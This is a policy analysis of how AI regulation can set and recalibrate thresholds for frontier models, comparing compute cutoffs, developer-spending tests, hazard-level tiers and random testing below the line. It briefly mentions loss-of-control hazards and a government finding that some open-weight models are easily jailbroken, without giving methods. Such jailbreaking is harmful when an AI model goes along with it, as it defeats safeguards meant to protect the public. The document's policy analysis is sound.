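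Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list of criteria that the Commission must take into account, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The usual compute formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, so an official who relied on those two quantities would repeat the compute test and find few of its misses. The quality of the data and the number of people a model may affect, which the recital allows the Commission to consider, add information that the compute test lacks. The Commission can also amend the criteria by delegated act, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

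Setting the cutoff relative to the largest training run helps keep the upper tier from filling with models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would be flagged if the cutoff included every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median was 14 to 16 newly flagged models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. This count stays stable because the cutoff rises with the largest runs. For fixed cutoffs, their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

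The largest publicly known run used nearly 10^27 FLOP, so this rule would now put the line at about 10^26, the same as the American laws. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the relative line would rise to 5 × 10^26 while the legal one stayed at 10^26. If efficiency also improved threefold in that year, a dangerous capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^25. A developer could then use up to 15 times the compute needed for that capability and stay below the relative line. A relative line therefore suits the frontier target but becomes steadily less suited to the danger target.

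It also makes each developer's duties depend on how much compute its rivals use, which they may keep secret. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the cutoff would rise to 10^27, and every company below that would leave the upper tier even though its own models had not changed. If the size of the largest run were secret, nobody else could calculate the cutoff. A regulator could largely solve both problems by collecting compute totals in confidence and publishing one figure each January that applies for the whole year.

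### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the leading models. Budgets are also easier than compute for legislators without technical training to understand.

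The main gain is that a covered company's duties can extend to everything it does. A developer's efficient models would no longer be exempt merely because training them took less than 10^26 FLOP, as several Claude models are in California. The duties could also cover risks that testing a single model would not reveal, such as a stolen training method, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or many small models working together.

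In the earlier example, 30 of the 200 models were dangerous, and the compute line flagged 20 models, including 12 of the dangerous ones. If five large companies had built 50 of the 200, including 21 of the dangerous ones, a rule that covered those companies would have a sensitivity of 70 percent instead of 40. Precision would fall from 60 to 42 percent, but the extra false alarms would add little cost because each company would pay for one compliance system however many models it had.

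The nine dangerous models at other companies would still fall outside the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They respond more convincingly to the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking and labour law, and with so few companies at the frontier, a sham split would be conspicuous.

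Their $1 billion trigger is less clear-cut than the figure suggests, because the spending counts only if it is meant to produce a model with broad abilities comparable to or above typical human cognition. A carmaker that spends heavily on driving software would probably fall outside, but a robotics company's status might be disputed. Michigan's House Bill 4668 is simpler. As Reason Foundation describes it, the bill has no compute test and applies to any organisation that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model.

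For now, the research group LawAI disagrees and prefers compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because compute best combines a clear, verifiable measurement with some correlation to risk. The better choice depends largely on where dangerous models will come from. If nearly all come from a few rich companies, a company test misses little and covers more of what those companies do. If training becomes cheap enough that many developers can build dangerous models, neither test works well, but a compute threshold at least applies to anyone who trains a model above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise in which a company becomes regulated once it trains a single model above 10^26 FLOP, but then has duties for all its risky activities.

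### Tiers set by measured hazard

A US proposal of November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would replace the proxy with a direct measurement. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would base these levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would have full access to check whether a model's safeguards match its risk.

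With several levels, the cost-ratio rule applies at each boundary. A $1 million safeguard and a $50 million safeguard are justified at different probabilities of danger, so it can be reasonable to require only the cheaper one for a given model. Under a compute threshold with a single set of duties, every model above the threshold is subject to the same requirements.

This design could reduce both misses and false alarms, but the examiners' work would have all the weaknesses of danger evaluations, including the risk that testers fail to elicit some abilities. It would also still require screening, because the examiners would go to companies "developing the most advanced AI models", and someone has to decide which those are. A government with a limited number of examiners would probably choose companies by compute or spending, and a dangerous model at a company it didn't choose would never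 receive a hazard level.

California's November recommendations partly avoid that gap. The Governor of California describes baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, which amount to a bottom tier with no cutoff. In the earlier example, 20 of about 2 million public models were dangerous, or 0.001 percent. If missing a dangerous model costs $500 million, the cost-ratio rule would justify a duty on all public models only if it cost less than about $5,000 per model. Standards that apply to companies, as California proposes, can cost more.

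### Keeping the rule calibrated

All these calculations go out of date. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of three each year, a cutoff aimed at that capability has to fall at the same rate, while a cutoff aimed at the frontier has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A statute should therefore state which target its cutoff serves, so that an agency told to keep it current knows whether to raise or lower it. A law with both aims needs two cutoffs, each with its own separately drafted duties.

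Delay in adopting a new cutoff matters as much as the schedule for resetting it. In the earlier example with threefold gains, a line that started with perfect sensitivity caught 59 percent of dangerous models after one year and 35 percent after two. An agency that could reset the line every year would keep sensitivity from falling below 59 percent. If the agency could only recommend a change, and the legislature took another year to adopt it, sensitivity would fall to 35 percent before the line moved.

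California has considered the faster arrangement twice. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the Legislature.

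There are reasons to be wary of letting agencies adjust a compute threshold. A developer planning a training run a year ahead wants to know where the line will be, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that agencies will have the expertise to keep adjusting it well. LawAI counters that any threshold will become obsolete, so quick and easy updating should be a core part of the design. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require the regulator to review the compute line on a fixed cycle, and later to adopt a definition based on capabilities. Its blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but expiry can't replace regular review, since threefold annual gains would compound to almost 20,000-fold over that period.

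A legislature that wants the cutoff to change quickly and predictably could write the expected change into the statute. The cutoff might fall to a third of its previous value each January unless the agency published evidence for a different figure, with a limit on how far the cutoff could move in one year. Developers could then plan around the default, and the cutoff would still change if the agency did nothing.

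The evidence should come partly from random tests of models below the line, grouped by compute so that the agency can see what happens just beneath it. The agency can then compare the share of dangerous models it finds there with the cutoff. A lower cutoff takes more tests to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 29 percent, testers need nine harmless results in a row. They need about 77 for a cutoff of 3.8 percent and about 1,500 for 0.2 percent, which is more models than anyone could sensibly test.

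Where duties are light and the cutoff is low, random testing can therefore show that a line is too high, but it can hardly ever show that the line is low enough, which takes far more tests. If the true share were 0.2 percent, a sample of 60 would contain at least one dangerous model about 11 percent of the time and two or more less than 1 percent of the time, so finding two would be a strong reason to lower the line. At $200,000 per evaluation, the sample would cost $12 million, much less than the $500 million cost of a single miss.

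A random testing programme could start most easily with open-weight models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has already examined DeepSeek models that the Carnegie Endowment says fall below the American threshold. It found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those results concern weak safeguards, and a random testing programme would also have to measure what the models can do once the safeguards are removed.

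Such a programme needs more skilled testers than California now has. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, advises the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also describes the choice of which companies the policy should cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.
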